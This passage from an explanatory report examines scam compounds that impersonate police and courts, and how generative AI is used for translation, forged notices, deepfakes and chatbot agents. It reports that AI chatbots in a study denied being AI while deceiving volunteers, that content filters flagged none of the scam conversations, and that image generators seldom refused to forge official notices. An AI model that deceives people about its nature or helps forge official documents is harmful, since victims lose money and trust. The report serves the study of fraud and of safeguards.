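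The tenant groups ran the frauds. Different floors seem to have served different target countries, with their own training rooms and booths. Nobody has identified the scriptwriters, but writing scripts was evidently a separate job. *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border where 10,000 workers scammed people* (Wu, 2026) describes a 24-page character sketch from the O'Smach Resort, a separate, larger compound that the Thai army opened to journalists in April. Its subject, "Mila", was a widow who had grown rich trading gold options. The sketch, which included her childhood, a bereavement and an uncle in South Africa, was meant to help callers start online relationships with Americans. Royal Hill had romance scripts as well as police ones, so its tenants could presumably switch between frauds.

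Callers often failed. In October 2025 someone at Royal Hill wrote in a notebook that the day's calls had drawn "only abuse and scam answers". The victims in court cases are the few who stayed on the line. A compound can make money despite many refusals if labour is cheap and one success brings in a family's savings.

After a victim pays, other specialists move the money. Jason Tower of the research organisation Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime told Reuters that many syndicate operators are also involved with casinos, which help them hide what they earn. INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) describes how some Southeast Asian centres have bought phishing kits, ready-made tools for stealing passwords, from Eastern European networks and laundered the proceeds through South Asian networks. Delphine Schantz of the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC)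 compared the arrangement to "corporate franchising" (Koroleva, 2026, *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy*). A gang can therefore stage a false arrest without knowing how to launder money, and closing one tenant's office leaves the landlord and the launderers in business.

### Who works there

The person playing the officer may be a prisoner. Pornpen Aimhun, who eventually escaped, had answered a Facebook advertisement for a web administrator. A man from Madagascar who worked in a compound next to Royal Hill told Reuters that his captors took his passport and returned it only after the Thai bombing began. Other workers choose the job. A Thai court gave a five-year prison sentence to a man who had worked voluntarily at Royal Hill as a low-level scammer. Researchers who spoke to nearly 100 compound survivors write in The Conversation that some people joined willingly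 out of need and then found that they could not leave.

The UN human rights office estimates that the industry involves about 300,000 workers in the region. INTERPOL counts trafficked victims of nearly 80 nationalities, up from 66 in early 2025.

Recruiting abroad gives the gangs languages and accents as well as labour. *Scammers impersonate judges in India scheme* (So, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that workers freed from compounds told police their bosses sometimes coached them in acting and regional accents. According to the article, the fraud has spread less in the West because too few callers can pass for Americans or other Westerners. Gangs may be trying to recruit more who can, since UNODC found industry-linked advertisements seeking speakers of English, German, Polish, Dutch and several other European languages.

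Scam compounds have already built imitation police offices. Tower said that investigators had found sets in Cambodia copying the FBI, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, and British and Australian forces, and he called the centres "basically like a global supermarket of fake police stations". Police in several countries think the designers had studied the real offices, because the copies were accurate in small details, although the misplaced Chinese tunic suggests that some sets were less accurate than others.

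### How large the losses are

In July 2026 UNODC estimated that scams had cost people in East Asia, Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in 2025. RTHK's *Online scam losses at least tripled to US$114b in 2025* (2026) compares this with the agency's 2023 range of $18 billion to $37 billion. The earlier range, from UNODC (2024), covered only East and Southeast Asia, so some of the rise may come from counting two more countries. INTERPOL gives a worldwide figure of $442 billion for 2025, which it took from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, an anti-fraud association, and a partner company.

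Nobody can add up such losses directly, because many victims never report them. Estimators generally use one of two methods. The first multiplies the losses that police and banks record to allow for unreported ones. Assuming that one victim in ten reports the crime, instead of one in five, doubles the total. The second asks a sample of adults what they lost and scales the answers up to the whole population. If a survey of 1,000 people stands for 50 million adults, each respondent represents 50,000 people, so one person who claims a loss of $20,000 adds $1 billion to the total. Either method could produce an estimate that is too high or too low, which is a reason to treat the published figures as orders of magnitude.

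The regional figure covers residents' losses to scammers of any kind, including local ones, and leaves out Americans and Indians who paid a gang in Cambodia, so it also does not measure what the compounds earn. UNODC separately estimated the scam centres' own profits at just under $40 billion a year, according to Africanews' *UN warns on global crime expansion* (2025). Sims estimates that the industry in Cambodia alone could be worth $12.5 billion to $19 billion a year, at least a quarter of the size of the country's economy.

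Scams that impersonate officials account for a small part of any of these totals. INTERPOL's definition of fraud also covers fake investments, romance fraud, sextortion, false insurance claims and e-mails that trick companies into paying the wrong account. In the United States, people reported losing nearly $798 million to government impersonators in 2025, less than 4 percent of the nearly $21 billion that the FBI recorded for all scams. The Takshashila Institution puts Japan's losses to fake police that year at roughly 57 billion rupees (about $650 million), and India's losses to digital arrest at 6.44 billion rupees (about $73 million) in 17,264 cases.

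Figures for Indian losses to digital arrest scams are inconsistent. Frank on Fraud's *Digital Arrest Scams Explained* (2026), by a fraud blogger citing police data, gives 16.16 billion rupees for the first nine months of 2024, more than twice the figure for all of 2025. Either the fraud shrank quickly or the police changed how they count it. According to So, Justice Surya Kant of India's Supreme Court said that digital arrests took almost $6 billion between 2021 and 2025. That is so far above the police figures that it probably includes other kinds of online fraud.

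One case links a compound more firmly to official impersonation. Singapore Police Force's *Singaporean man believed to be a member of an organised criminal group* (2025) attributes at least 438 cases, with losses of at least S$41 million (about S$94,000 per case), to one group in a Phnom Penh compound. But not every gang needs a compound. The Indian police analysis cited by Frank on Fraud traced 45 to 46 percent of digital arrest operations to Southeast Asia, and 30 to 40 percent of the criminal activity to people inside India.

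### Raids and dispersal

Governments have closed many large sites since late 2025. In October 2025 Myanmar's army entered KK Park, a huge compound on the Thai border, and about 1,500 workers fled into Thailand. Fortune (2025) reports that civil society groups found parts of the compound still running. In January 2026 Cambodia arrested Chen Zhi, a casino owner accused of running major scam operations, and sent him to China. The Star's *Fraudsters flee 'scam city'* (2026) describes hundreds of people then leaving a suspected centre in Sihanoukville with suitcases, computer monitors and pets. By early February more than 100,000 people had left compounds across Cambodia.

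Few of the workers met the police as they left. According to *Cambodia says it has closed almost 200 scam centers in fraud crackdown*, the authorities made no arrests inside the Kampot complex because they lacked the officers to hold everyone who was leaving. By September, Cambodia said that in twelve months it had investigated 832 suspected sites, dismantled 86 compounds, including every large one, and brought almost 4,000 people to court (Wong, 2026, *Cambodia accuses Thailand of using scam crackdowns as excuse for attacks*). The low number of prosecutions is partly appropriate, since many of the workers were victims, but it also left most of the willing ones free to start again.

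Schantz called Cambodia's efforts laudable, but in late October Amnesty International linked Cambodian soldiers and police to companies that guarded the compounds (Seoung, 2026, *Cambodian Soldiers, Police Tied to Firms Guarding Abusive Scam Compounds, Amnesty Says*). If Amnesty is right, some of the state's officers had an interest in the sites the state was closing.

Many gangs moved instead of stopping. Tower said in early 2026 that by some estimates as many as 100,000 scammers had gathered in Poipet, another Cambodian border town, and that syndicates there were starting to leave for places such as Sri Lanka. INTERPOL has reports of new centres in the Middle East and North Africa, Central America and West Africa. Seong Jae Shin, a UNODC analyst, said of the raided centres that "none of the operations stopped" because they had moved into villas and other properties. Associated Press' *U.N.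 reports Southeast Asia’s criminal networks are using tech* (2026) quotes him as saying this makes them much harder for the Cambodian authorities to attack.

Gangs in smaller premises also stage police stations differently. Benedikt Hofmann, another UNODC official, told Faulder and Kobayashi that cells in countries with stricter policing work from office buildings and suburban houses, and that closing one leaves the others running. He called the O'Smach sets "dated" and said that newer compounds often do without them. Gangs with better equipment put a green screen behind the caller and add the police station by computer, which costs far less than a physical set.

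## What generative AI adds, and how much of the work is still human

Criminals can impersonate officials without AI, using a green screen and an actor in a uniform, and gangs were posing as prosecutors years before the public could use software that writes letters or draws documents on request. Generative AI can now translate, write replies and scripts, produce images of documents, clone voices, swap faces, and power agents, which are programs that can hold a whole conversation without a person. There is good evidence that criminals use it for the written parts. The evidence that they use it for voices and faces on calls from false officials is much weaker, and nobody has shown that an AI agent ran any of the digital arrests described above.

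### Translation and written replies

The most direct evidence comes from AI companies, which can read what fraudsters type into their products. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a group of accounts very likely run from Cambodia. OpenAI banned the accounts and named the operation "False Witness". The group targeted people who had already lost money to fraud and offered to get it back. It invented at least six law firms and impersonated real attorneys and the Internet Crime Complaint Center, the FBI unit where Americans report online fraud.

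Advertisements and social media posts led people to the firms' websites, which sent them on to private messaging apps. On the false FBI site, the button for filing a complaint opened a Telegram chat with an impostor. The supposed lawyers said they worked under the supervision of the International Criminal Court, which tries people for crimes such as genocide and does not recover stolen savings. They promised to charge nothing until the client had the money back, then asked for a 15 percent "service fee" before releasing it, or for a deposit to activate an account, and explained how to pay in cryptocurrency. These victims came forward as complainants, whereas a digital arrest begins with an accusation against the victim. Both schemes isolated victims with a bogus confidentiality agreement that discouraged them from seeking help elsewhere.

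The scammers mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from their targets. Some asked for a reply in "American English" or in the style of a lawyer. Fewer accounts used it to make fake documents, including attorney registration records and a membership card for the New York State Bar Association. Translation lets a worker who knows no English correspond with an American for weeks in a professional tone.

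OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a network that probably worked in or around Poipet, the Cambodian border town where many scammers gathered after the raids. WhatsApp investigators supplied the lead. The network ran investment, romance and gambling frauds, and some of its members posed as law enforcement agencies and told people to pay fines for serious crimes. They used ChatGPT to write and translate messages and to produce images of forged passports and legal notices. They told targets to keep the conversations secret and to send screenshots of their transfers as proof. Demanding a fine is simpler than the Indian script, in which the victim expects to get the money back.

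In both cases OpenAI relied mainly on what the scammers had typed. Their messages suggested that individual victims of both False Witness and the Poipet network had lost thousands of dollars. The Poipet network may have been in contact with hundreds of people, but OpenAI does not know their total losses. It could not verify any of the reported losses in either case, and scammers who report to a boss may exaggerate. The FBI and at least one impersonated law firm issued public warnings about False Witness, which provides some outside confirmation of that scheme. The Poipet accounts also held records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, and references to detention and escape attempts, but OpenAI could not determine whether any particular worker was there by force.

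The two cases prove that people who pose as officials use AI, but not how many do. OpenAI can see only how its own customers use its models, and a gang can run a freely available model on its own computers, where no company can monitor its use. The February report describes a person associated with Chinese law enforcement who used ChatGPT to edit status reports on what those reports called "cyber special operations". The status reports described forging documents and impersonating American officials to intimidate critics of the Chinese government. OpenAI could read these descriptions, but ChatGPT was used only to edit them, and the operations themselves also used AI models that the staff ran locally.

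### Scripts and the people who follow them

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examines romance-baiting, in which a scammer befriends someone online for weeks and then steers them to a false investment site. The researchers interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficked, and 30 held higher positions such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. The study found that the groups already made wide use of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, and that some had teams building their own translation systems.

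Yet much of the writing was routine before AI arrived. A Malaysian held in Myanmar, interviewed anonymously, described being given scripted dialogues to copy and paste. In one Myanmar division with about 300 staff, 87 percent worked on making contact and building trust. The other 13 percent managed the operation, built its technology, laundered money and took over victims from low-level workers when it was time to extract a large payment.

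This division of labour suggests that machines could first take over the repetitive conversational work done by the 87 percent. The handover to senior staff implies that managers do not trust an ordinary worker, let alone a program, with the most valuable moment. The percentage cannot be assumed to hold for false police calls, where people speak instead of typing. But a digital arrest divides the work in a similar way, with a junior caller who finds the victim and a "senior officer" who takes the money.

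AI probably saves a gang little work on writing the arrest script, which the gang writes once and reuses with few changes from victim to victim. It could save more work on adapting the script to another country's agencies and language. Royal Hill had scripts in several languages, but nobody has established whether people or software translated them.

### Images of documents

The Poipet network shows that criminals generate legal notices with AI. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study from October, tested how readily image generators cooperate by sending 669 harmful requests to 11 of them. FVH stands for "functional visual harm", meaning harm that comes from what an image lets someone do. Earlier safety tests looked mainly for pornography, gore and hateful images, and a fake official letter contains none of these.

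The generators refused 2.45 percent of the requests on average, or about 16 out of 669. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused the most, at 5.38 percent (36 requests), and Alibaba's Wan 2.7 Image refused the fewest, at 0.45 percent (3 requests). Three AI models then scored how well each picture would serve its harmful purpose on a scale from 1 to 5, and the generators' averages ranged from 3.46 to 4.20. People who independently rated 300 of the images gave similar scores. GPT Image 2 produced the most usable images despite refusing most often, and in general the generators that followed instructions best made the most useful fakes. Better image quality therefore makes forgery more effective unless refusals also improve.

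One of the benchmark's five types of harm, "authority mimicry", covers images that make a misleading message believable by giving it the apparent backing of an institution or a professional. In one example, GPT Image 2 drew a contaminated-water warning from an invented national health authority, with a masthead, an emergency label, a district map, a seal and a signature. A reader has no reason to believe the water is contaminated other than the notice's official appearance. Zhu and colleagues treat "evidence fabrication", the making of false records and credentials, as a separate type. The forged freeze order in Ambala had elements of both, since it issued a command in an agency's name and also served as proof that the case existed.

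Zhu and colleagues tested five dedicated safety detectors on 500 images that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful, and the detectors caught between 1.6 and 44 percent. A general-purpose model, GPT-5.4, caught 62.6 percent when it applied a general safety policy and 90.8 percent when it worked through specific questions about each type of harm. It raised no false alarms on 200 harmless images, though with a sample that small the true false-alarm rate could still be about 1.5 percent. The harmless images also came from GPT Image 2, so the test does not show how often the method would flag a genuine court paper.

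Forged court papers pose a further difficulty. The best method flags an official-looking image only if its content also appears misleading, dangerous or contradictory. This rule is sensible, because otherwise the method would flag every real summons. But a well-made false summons may contain no visible error, and a program that examines only the picture cannot determine whether a court issued it.

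The benchmark's mix of requests does not reflect what criminals ask for, and its scores describe how useful an image appears, not whether it deceived anyone. Zhu and colleagues also used placeholders for sensitive identifiers in the requests, which may have made some of them look more innocent and lowered the number of refusals. But the scoring assumed that nobody would crop a disclaimer out of the picture. A fraudster would do that at once, and would also crop out any label that the law requires a generator to add.

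In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (January 2026) concluded that people may overestimate the risk of forgeries that would satisfy a forensic examiner. The study tested whether public image models could create identity cards from scratch, place a template in a realistic photograph, replace a portrait and insert text. The models reproduced the general layout and colours but failed on the details that a document examiner checks. Some of the lettering was gibberish, and several models put pictures of bears on Californian driving licences, presumably because the state flag has one. When they edited an existing document, they smoothed away fine security patterns and tiny print, and portraits that should have looked laser-engraved looked like ordinary digital photographs.

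Vinogradov's single-author study was qualitative, and its examples were chosen to illustrate, not to rank the models. Some of the models were several years old, and part of the list of faults is probably out of date, since GPT Image 2 scored 4.64 out of 5 in FVH-Bench for following instructions, a measure that included text quality. But the two studies conflict less than they seem to, because FVH-Bench measured whether an image looked convincing to an ordinary viewer, while Vinogradov assessed whether it would survive expert inspection. Even in FVH-Bench, fabricated evidence was the least usable type of image, averaging 3.57, and forged identities and credentials within that category scored 3.55.

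Victims on a call don't inspect a document as an expert would. Vinogradov points out that people look at faces all day and so notice when one seems wrong, whereas few have ever studied how a document is printed. Any remaining signs of forgery tend to disappear in a small, compressed or blurred picture, which is how a document sent by WhatsApp reaches a phone. The Sachdevas had presumably never seen a real freeze order to compare with the false one, and they were on the line with an "officer" and under orders to tell nobody. A court order is also much easier to fake than an identity card, because it has no hologram or engraved portrait that a generator could get wrong, and even a genuine electronic summons may carry only an image of a seal. Even an expert might have to ask the court whether a perfect copy was genuine.

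Some convincing forgeries involve little AI. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Pavan Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of research on identity documents, describes OnlyFake, an underground site that sold pictures of false passports and driving licences for about $15 each. Its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000, but the plea does not establish how much of the work the AI did. The survey calls the documents AI-generated, as the site's advertising implied. Vinogradov thinks it more likely that OnlyFake filled in fixed templates and used AI only for extras such as portraits and signatures. Files from a similar site, VerifTools, contained traces of ordinary image-editing software.

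Government hackers have also used these tools. Das and colleagues report that Kimsuky, a North Korean group, forged South Korean military identity cards with generative AI in 2025 and used them in deceptive e-mails to people in the defence sector. The same researchers tested the strongest public detectors on synthetic identity cards that were new to the detectors, and even the best accepted more than a quarter of the fakes. Generators often distort letters when they edit documents in non-Latin scripts, which may still help some victims recognise a forgery, but it would not have helped anyone whose forged order was in English.

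### Voices and faces

INTERPOL warns that criminals can buy "synthetic identity kits" containing video avatars and cloned voices, and that ten seconds of recorded speech are enough to copy someone's voice. The warning's source is a press release from Group-IB, a company that sells protection against cybercrime. The warning is at most evidence of what is on sale. INTERPOL also reports a rise in fake kidnappings, in which criminals use AI-made images and videos of a person's relatives to demand a ransom, but it does not say how many there have been.

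Vinogradov recalls a 2019 case in which fraudsters used AI software to imitate a chief executive's voice and obtained $243,000. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call. According to the police, the other participants were deepfakes of colleagues. The Arup call is the nearest documented parallel to a fabricated hearing, because several false authorities appeared together and confirmed one another's story.

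In both of these frauds, the copy was valuable because the victim knew the person being copied. Someone under digital arrest has usually never met the officer. Weber's account of legal authority implies that people obey the office rather than the person holding it, so any confident stranger in a uniform is enough. A cloned voice adds little unless the supposed official is famous.

The false Chief Justice is such a case. D. Y. Chandrachud's face and voice are easy to find online, so a gang with good face-swapping software would have had good reason to show him. But the textile chairman S. P. Oswal only heard the supposed judge, and although the Mumbai woman saw hers, the published accounts do not establish that software altered the man's face. Apparently it was enough to keep the judge off camera, or to show an actor in a robe to someone who may not have known what Chandrachud looked like.

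The evidence of face-swapping is better for romance fraud. Gressel and colleagues found that when a target insisted on a video call, workers sometimes used deepfake tools and sometimes had a real person briefly play the part. Such calls were rare. Analysts have also traced cryptocurrency payments from scam operations to sellers of face-swapping software. These payments show that gangs buy the tools, but not whether they use them to impersonate police officers, lovers or investment advisers. Face-swapping would be harder in a digital arrest than in a short romantic call because the picture might have to stay convincing for days, although a gang can avoid the problem by switching off its own camera and keeping the victim's on.

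### Agents that hold the whole conversation

INTERPOL says that AI agents can plan and carry out an entire fraud, citing an August 2025 threat report by the AI company Anthropic. But the steps it lists are collecting passwords, breaking into computer systems, selecting valuable data and calculating a ransom. These are steps in extortion by hacking, where the agent deals mostly with machines, so they do not show that an agent can keep a frightened person on the phone.

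A case in OpenAI's February report comes closer. The company banned a Cambodian network it called "Date Bait", which ran a fake dating agency for Indonesian men. Advertisements aimed at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining led to a chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot asked what kind of woman and relationship they wanted, then sent them to Telegram. There, the men dealt with both automated messages and human workers using ChatGPT. A "mentor" pressed each man to pay for a series of tasks, and the scammers finally tried for one larger payment, which they called the "kill". OpenAI thought the network was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month, though once again it could not check the scammers' own figures, which suggested they took thousands of dollars a day.

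A program greeted and sorted the targets, and people joined in when money was involved. Insiders described the same pattern to Gressel and colleagues, who tested whether the work has to be divided this way. They told 22 volunteers that they would exchange messages with two people for a week, but one of the two was a language model set up to text like a human. The volunteers reported trusting the model more, and when asked to do something, they complied in 46 percent of cases with the model and 18 percent with the human operators.

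The gap in compliance amounts to about six of the 22 people, so its size is very uncertain. The result is still useful because the volunteers, like real victims, did not know they were talking to software. Chatbots have also improved since the test and can now sustain a long written conversation. Commercial safeguards did not prevent the deception. Systems from all the major companies that the researchers tested would deny being an AI, and harmful-content filters flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations, probably because each message was friendly and harmless when read alone.

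It is harder to say how this would carry over to a false arrest. Threats of prison and demands for savings should be easier for a filter to notice than affectionate small talk, though Gressel and colleagues did not test such messages. Building trust over a week of friendly messages is also a different task from frightening someone into staying on camera. But round-the-clock surveillance like that in Ambala takes a lot of labour, and a program that could do it would let one gang hold many more people at once. There is no documented case of such a program being used so far.

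### How much difference AI makes

Criminals may use AI without it contributing much to their success. OpenAI has argued that AI-made content did not seem to be the decisive factor in the operations it disrupted. Some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, and the popularity of the accounts that published them seemed to explain the difference. OpenAI also judged that a scam's success depends significantly on how the scammers reach people, for example through targeted advertising, however much AI they use.

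That is plausible for false officials as well. A list of people's phone numbers and bank balances, like those at Royal Hill, may help a caller more than a better forged warrant. However, the posts OpenAI compared were all AI-generated, so differences among them can show that distribution matters, but not how the same operation would have done without AI. They also came from an online influence campaign, not a fraud. OpenAI itself calls the evidence on scams too fragmentary for reliable comparison, and it has an interest in the conclusion because it sells AI.

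The best-known figure on the opposite side is also weaker than it looks. In March 2026 a press release from INTERPOL (2026) listed among its key findings that AI-enhanced fraud is "4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods". The release gives no source. The full assessment calls the number an estimate and cites a January post by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Jacqueline Burns Koven, who heads the company's work on cyber threats, set out the calculation for a US Senate committee the day after the post appeared (*Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, 2026).

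Chainalysis divided cryptocurrency scams into those whose wallets had made visible payments to Chinese sellers of AI tools, many of them on Telegram, and those with no such payments.

| Measure | Visible payments to AI sellers | No visible payments | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per scam | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median revenue per day | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

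The figure of 4.5 is therefore a ratio of revenues before costs, so INTERPOL's word "profitable" is wrong. The second group also includes some AI users. Burns Koven notes that many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, which the company cannot see. A gang that paid for ChatGPT with a credit card would count as having no link to AI. This misclassification may hide some of the real difference between the groups.

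A bigger problem is that the gangs chose their own tools. A large, well-organised gang can afford face-swapping software, and would earn more than a small gang even without it. According to the same testimony, scams that used phishing kits took in 688 times as much as regular scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk took in 238 times as much. A batch of false profiles is surely not some fifty times more valuable than AI. More likely, all these purchases are signs of a professional operation.

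Dividing daily revenue by daily transfers gives about $138 per payment for the scams linked to AI sellers and about $133 for the others. This estimate is rough because it divides a median by an average, but it suggests that the first group took many more payments, not larger ones. That fits the idea that AI helps scammers handle more victims at a time. Burns Koven agrees about the number of victims and also thinks that AI makes the larger scams more persuasive, though these figures offer less support for that. The figures don't cover the Mumbai or Ambala cases, in which the money left through bank transfers.

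The compound at Royal Hill kept its physical sets until the end of 2025, though a gang that could generate a convincing police station would hardly have needed to build one. The most likely explanation is cost, since a set can be reused for every call and a trafficked worker in a uniform is cheap. The sets may also predate the better AI tools, which would fit the move away from sets in newer compounds. AI should be more useful to the small cells that have moved into villas and office buildings, where there is no space for a mock courtroom and a police raid would find one quickly.

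False police calls still depend on people if, as So reported, a shortage of convincing callers has kept them rarer in the West. The gangs' advertisements for speakers of European languages also suggest this, because the gangs would need such speakers less if software could already give any worker a convincing German voice on a live call. Voice-altering tools could remove the obstacle, but the published cases do not include a compound that uses them to pose as Western police.

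A foreign accent still gives potential victims only partial protection. Americans lose large sums to government impersonators, although some of these frauds begin with a text message or come from callers outside the compounds. Someone at Royal Hill also thought an Australian police script was worth keeping. An accent no longer protects anyone from fraud that a gang can conduct in writing. False Witness did without voice calls, since its American targets read websites and exchanged messages in English that ChatGPT had translated or written.

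## Fake notices sent in bulk and forged orders served on third parties

Fraud conducted entirely in writing requires no actor, set or live video call. The simplest kind uses a fake notice, a message or document that falsely claims to come from a court or agency. Senders can put one on thousands of phones at once and lose little if almost everyone ignores it. A forged court or police order takes more care. Criminals sometimes show one to the victim, as in Ambala, but they can also serve it on a company that holds the victim's data or money, in which case the victim may never see it.

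### The court texts of 2026

In the spring of 2026, people across the United States received fake court texts about unpaid traffic fines. The US Federal Trade Commission reported a spike in complaints within a month. The National Center for State Courts' *Helping the public navigate the rise in texting scams* describes similar messages in eight states. The texts followed a wave of fake road-toll messages the year before, according to *Scam Alert* from AARP, an association for older Americans.

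The Alaska Court System's *Sample Fake Court Text* reproduces one of the messages in full. The message, headed "Driver's License Suspension Pending", cites Alaska Statute 28.15.181(g), so anyone who looked it up would find a real law on the right subject. As printed in FindLaw's *Alaska Statutes Title 28. Motor Vehicles § 28.15.181*, the subsection covers licences that a court has suspended until the person appears in court or pays the fine. But the statute describes a decision by a court, whereas the message threatens "automatic enforcement measures" starting the next day.

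The senders also gave a ticket number, AKTP240845312001, and an offence date of 15 February 2026. Only official records could show whether the ticket exists. The senders left out the driver's name, the car and the nature of the offence, presumably because they didn't know them. Jake Navarro, a sheriff's deputy in Florida, told AARP that such notices are generally "very vague" about the case but include details like statute numbers.

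The text calls the fine "long overdue", although the supposed offence was less than seven weeks old. It gives the deadline as 2 April in one sentence and 11:59 "tonight" in another, and most readers would probably act on whichever came sooner. The threatened extra cost is only $70, which many people would rather pay than dispute. The senders may not care much about the amount, since the FTC warns that they also try to steal card and Social Security numbers.

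The link starts with "alaska" and contains "dmv", for Division of Motor Vehicles, but it ends in ".shop", and anyone can register a .shop address. A final line tells the recipient to reply "A", reopen the message and click the link. Some phones disable links from unknown senders until the owner replies, so replying probably gets around that protection. Senior Voice Alaska's *Get a text from the DMV?* (2026) describes a version sent in the DMV's name and points out that the court system, not the DMV, collects traffic fines.

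The Colorado Judicial Branch's *Fraudulent court appearance text messages targeting Colorado residents* (2026) lists five mistakes in one campaign of fake texts. The texts named a "District Court of the State of Colorado" as the sender, but the state has 23 judicial districts and a real notice names one of them. The judge and clerk did not match public records, the case number did not follow the state's system, and the link led to an unofficial site. The texts also left out the date, time and place of the hearing.

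The false case numbers in Colorado began with CO-DC-2026-TR. A text published by the Arkansas Administrative Office of the Courts had the number AR-DC-2026-TR-47291, and one in the *Traffic Violation Scam Alert* from the Calaveras County Superior Court in California had CA HC 2026 TR 43809. These similarities suggest that the senders filled in one template for many states. *State of Texas Court Notice Scam Text*, on the security blog MalwareTips, found the same number, 273196, on notices for five states, with only the prefix changed.

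Senders adapted some templates poorly to new states. The Calaveras notice claimed to come from the California Supreme Court, which does not try traffic cases. The Supreme Court of Nevada (2026) warned about a "Final Court-Ordered Mandatory Collection Notice" that referred to a "Department of Safety & Homeland Security". Nevada has no department by that name but Tennessee does, so the senders may have adapted a notice meant for Tennessee drivers. In Massachusetts, the senders misspelled the state's name, Boston 25 News reported.

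Senders can easily correct mistakes like these, and some had already avoided them. A Delaware court official told the National Center for State Courts that the version there used the real state seal, the court's correct name and address, and a citation from the state code. The Arkansas text gave a hearing time of 9 a.m. on 3 April, so Colorado's advice to look for a missing date would not have exposed it. The demand for payment is a better warning sign, because a sender who drops it gives up the easiest way to make money. The California Attorney General's *Pay Up, You’re in Trouble* (2026) tells residents that courts never ask for payment by text, phone or email.

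By early April many senders had replaced the link with a QR code, according to TechRepublic's *New Scam Alert* (2026). A reader cannot see where a QR code leads before scanning it, so a suspicious web address ending like ".shop" no longer appears in the message.

Nobody has proved that AI produced these notices. The best evidence comes from King County, Washington, where the false hearing notices had what looked like the district court's seal. According to Shoreline Area News' *Public receiving fraudulent King County District Court hearing notices* (2026), the words in the seal were gibberish, a sign of AI. This is plausible because image generators often garble small lettering and, according to FVH-Bench, seldom refuse to draw such documents. But the gibberish is evidence about only one version of the notice. AARP says that AI makes official notices easy to copy, but doesn't show that these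 senders used it. The Delaware senders could have copied the seal from a website, and changing a state prefix doesn't require AI.

### People who came to court

About 200 people came to the Denver courthouse on a Friday in early May because of a fake summons sent by text. The notice offered a choice between attending a hearing and paying a small fine by QR code. Denver7's *Fake court summons text scam draws hundreds to Denver district court* reports that, according to security guards, all of them arrived within two hours of opening. CBS News' *Text scam brings 200 people to Denver County Court* reports that the scam targeted many Spanish speakers.

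Scam texts also brought people to courts in other states that spring. *Scam texts cause people to show up at court* (Alter, 2026) describes dozens of people at Connecticut courthouses. In Maricopa County, Arizona, 32 people came on one Wednesday in late April, and a reporter met about two dozen more in an hour the next morning. ABC15's *Scam texts send dozens of people to Maricopa court over fake fines* (2026) quotes one man who had driven for about five hours and another who had lost four hours' pay.

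Those costs help explain why the fraud works. Real traffic courts also make people choose between a modest fine and a morning off work, and an innocent person may decide that paying is cheaper. But the false hearing gave recipients a way to discover the fraud, because they could go to the courthouse, where a clerk could tell them there was no case. Callers in a digital arrest forbid their victims to speak to anyone, but a mass text cannot stop people from checking.

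The courts could count only the recipients who came in person. Carolyn Tyler, the Denver County Court's spokeswoman, told AARP that nobody knew how many people had scanned the code, though AARP thought that far more people had probably scanned it than had come to court. Police in Saskatchewan, Canada, told people who received a similar text in July that they need not report it if they had not clicked the link, according to MBC Radio's *RCMP warn about fake court summons text scam* (2026). This spares the police many calls, but it means that no one will know how many texts went out.

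The frauds have continued. Eastwood (2026) reports in *Scam Warning Issued By Authorities* on false "Notice of Default" papers in North Carolina in October. In December, a sheriff in Washington State warned about fake court summonses sent by email, according to 98.3 The KEY's *Benton County Sheriff's Office Warns of Fake Court Summons Emails Scam*.

A text from a court is not suspicious in itself in Colorado or Hawaii, because real courts there text people reminders of their hearings. Colorado's courts send reminders, including on the day before, and Hawaii's send them to people who have signed up, as Big Island Now's *Text scam targets Big Island residents with fake traffic violation summons* (2026) explains.

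### Turkey and Ukraine

A case from Batman, a city in south-eastern Turkey, is more directly attributed to AI. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Court Documents Used in Fraud Attempt in Batman, Turkey*, an entry in its database of AI incidents, reports that fraudsters used AI to create false court documents. They sent them to a resident over WhatsApp, threatened prison and demanded 30,000 lira (less than $1,000). The victim's lawyer recognised the fraud. However, the entry is itself an AI-written summary and does not explain how anyone established that AI had made the documents. It is therefore weaker evidence than OpenAI's account of the Poipet network, whose members asked ChatGPT for images of legal notices.

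Ukrainian officials have warned about false summonses without attributing them to AI. SUD.UA's *Scammers disguise themselves as government agencies* (2026) relays a Justice Ministry warning about impostors who send forged summonses, tell people they face criminal charges, and offer to "resolve the issue" for money. In the American texts the money is supposedly a fine, but the Ukrainian scammers invite the victim to bribe an official, so the fraud can work on someone who recognises that the payment is improper but believes that real officers take bribes.

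Other Ukrainian messages do not ask for money. Сереженок (2026), in *Шахраї маскуються під суд* ("Fraudsters disguise themselves as a court"), describes e-mails that summon people to a hearing in a criminal case and tell them to follow a link or install a file. Doing so lets the senders steal banking details or put malicious software on the device. The American advice to distrust any court that demands payment by text would not help people recognize these e-mails. Ukrainian courts also send genuine summonses by text message, under the sender name SUDPOVISTKA, which makes it harder to tell real summonses from fake ones.

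### Orders served on companies

When criminals send a forged order to a company instead of the person it concerns, they bypass the person most likely to know that it is false. The employee who handles it does not know whether the customer is under investigation, and the company may get into trouble for ignoring a real order.

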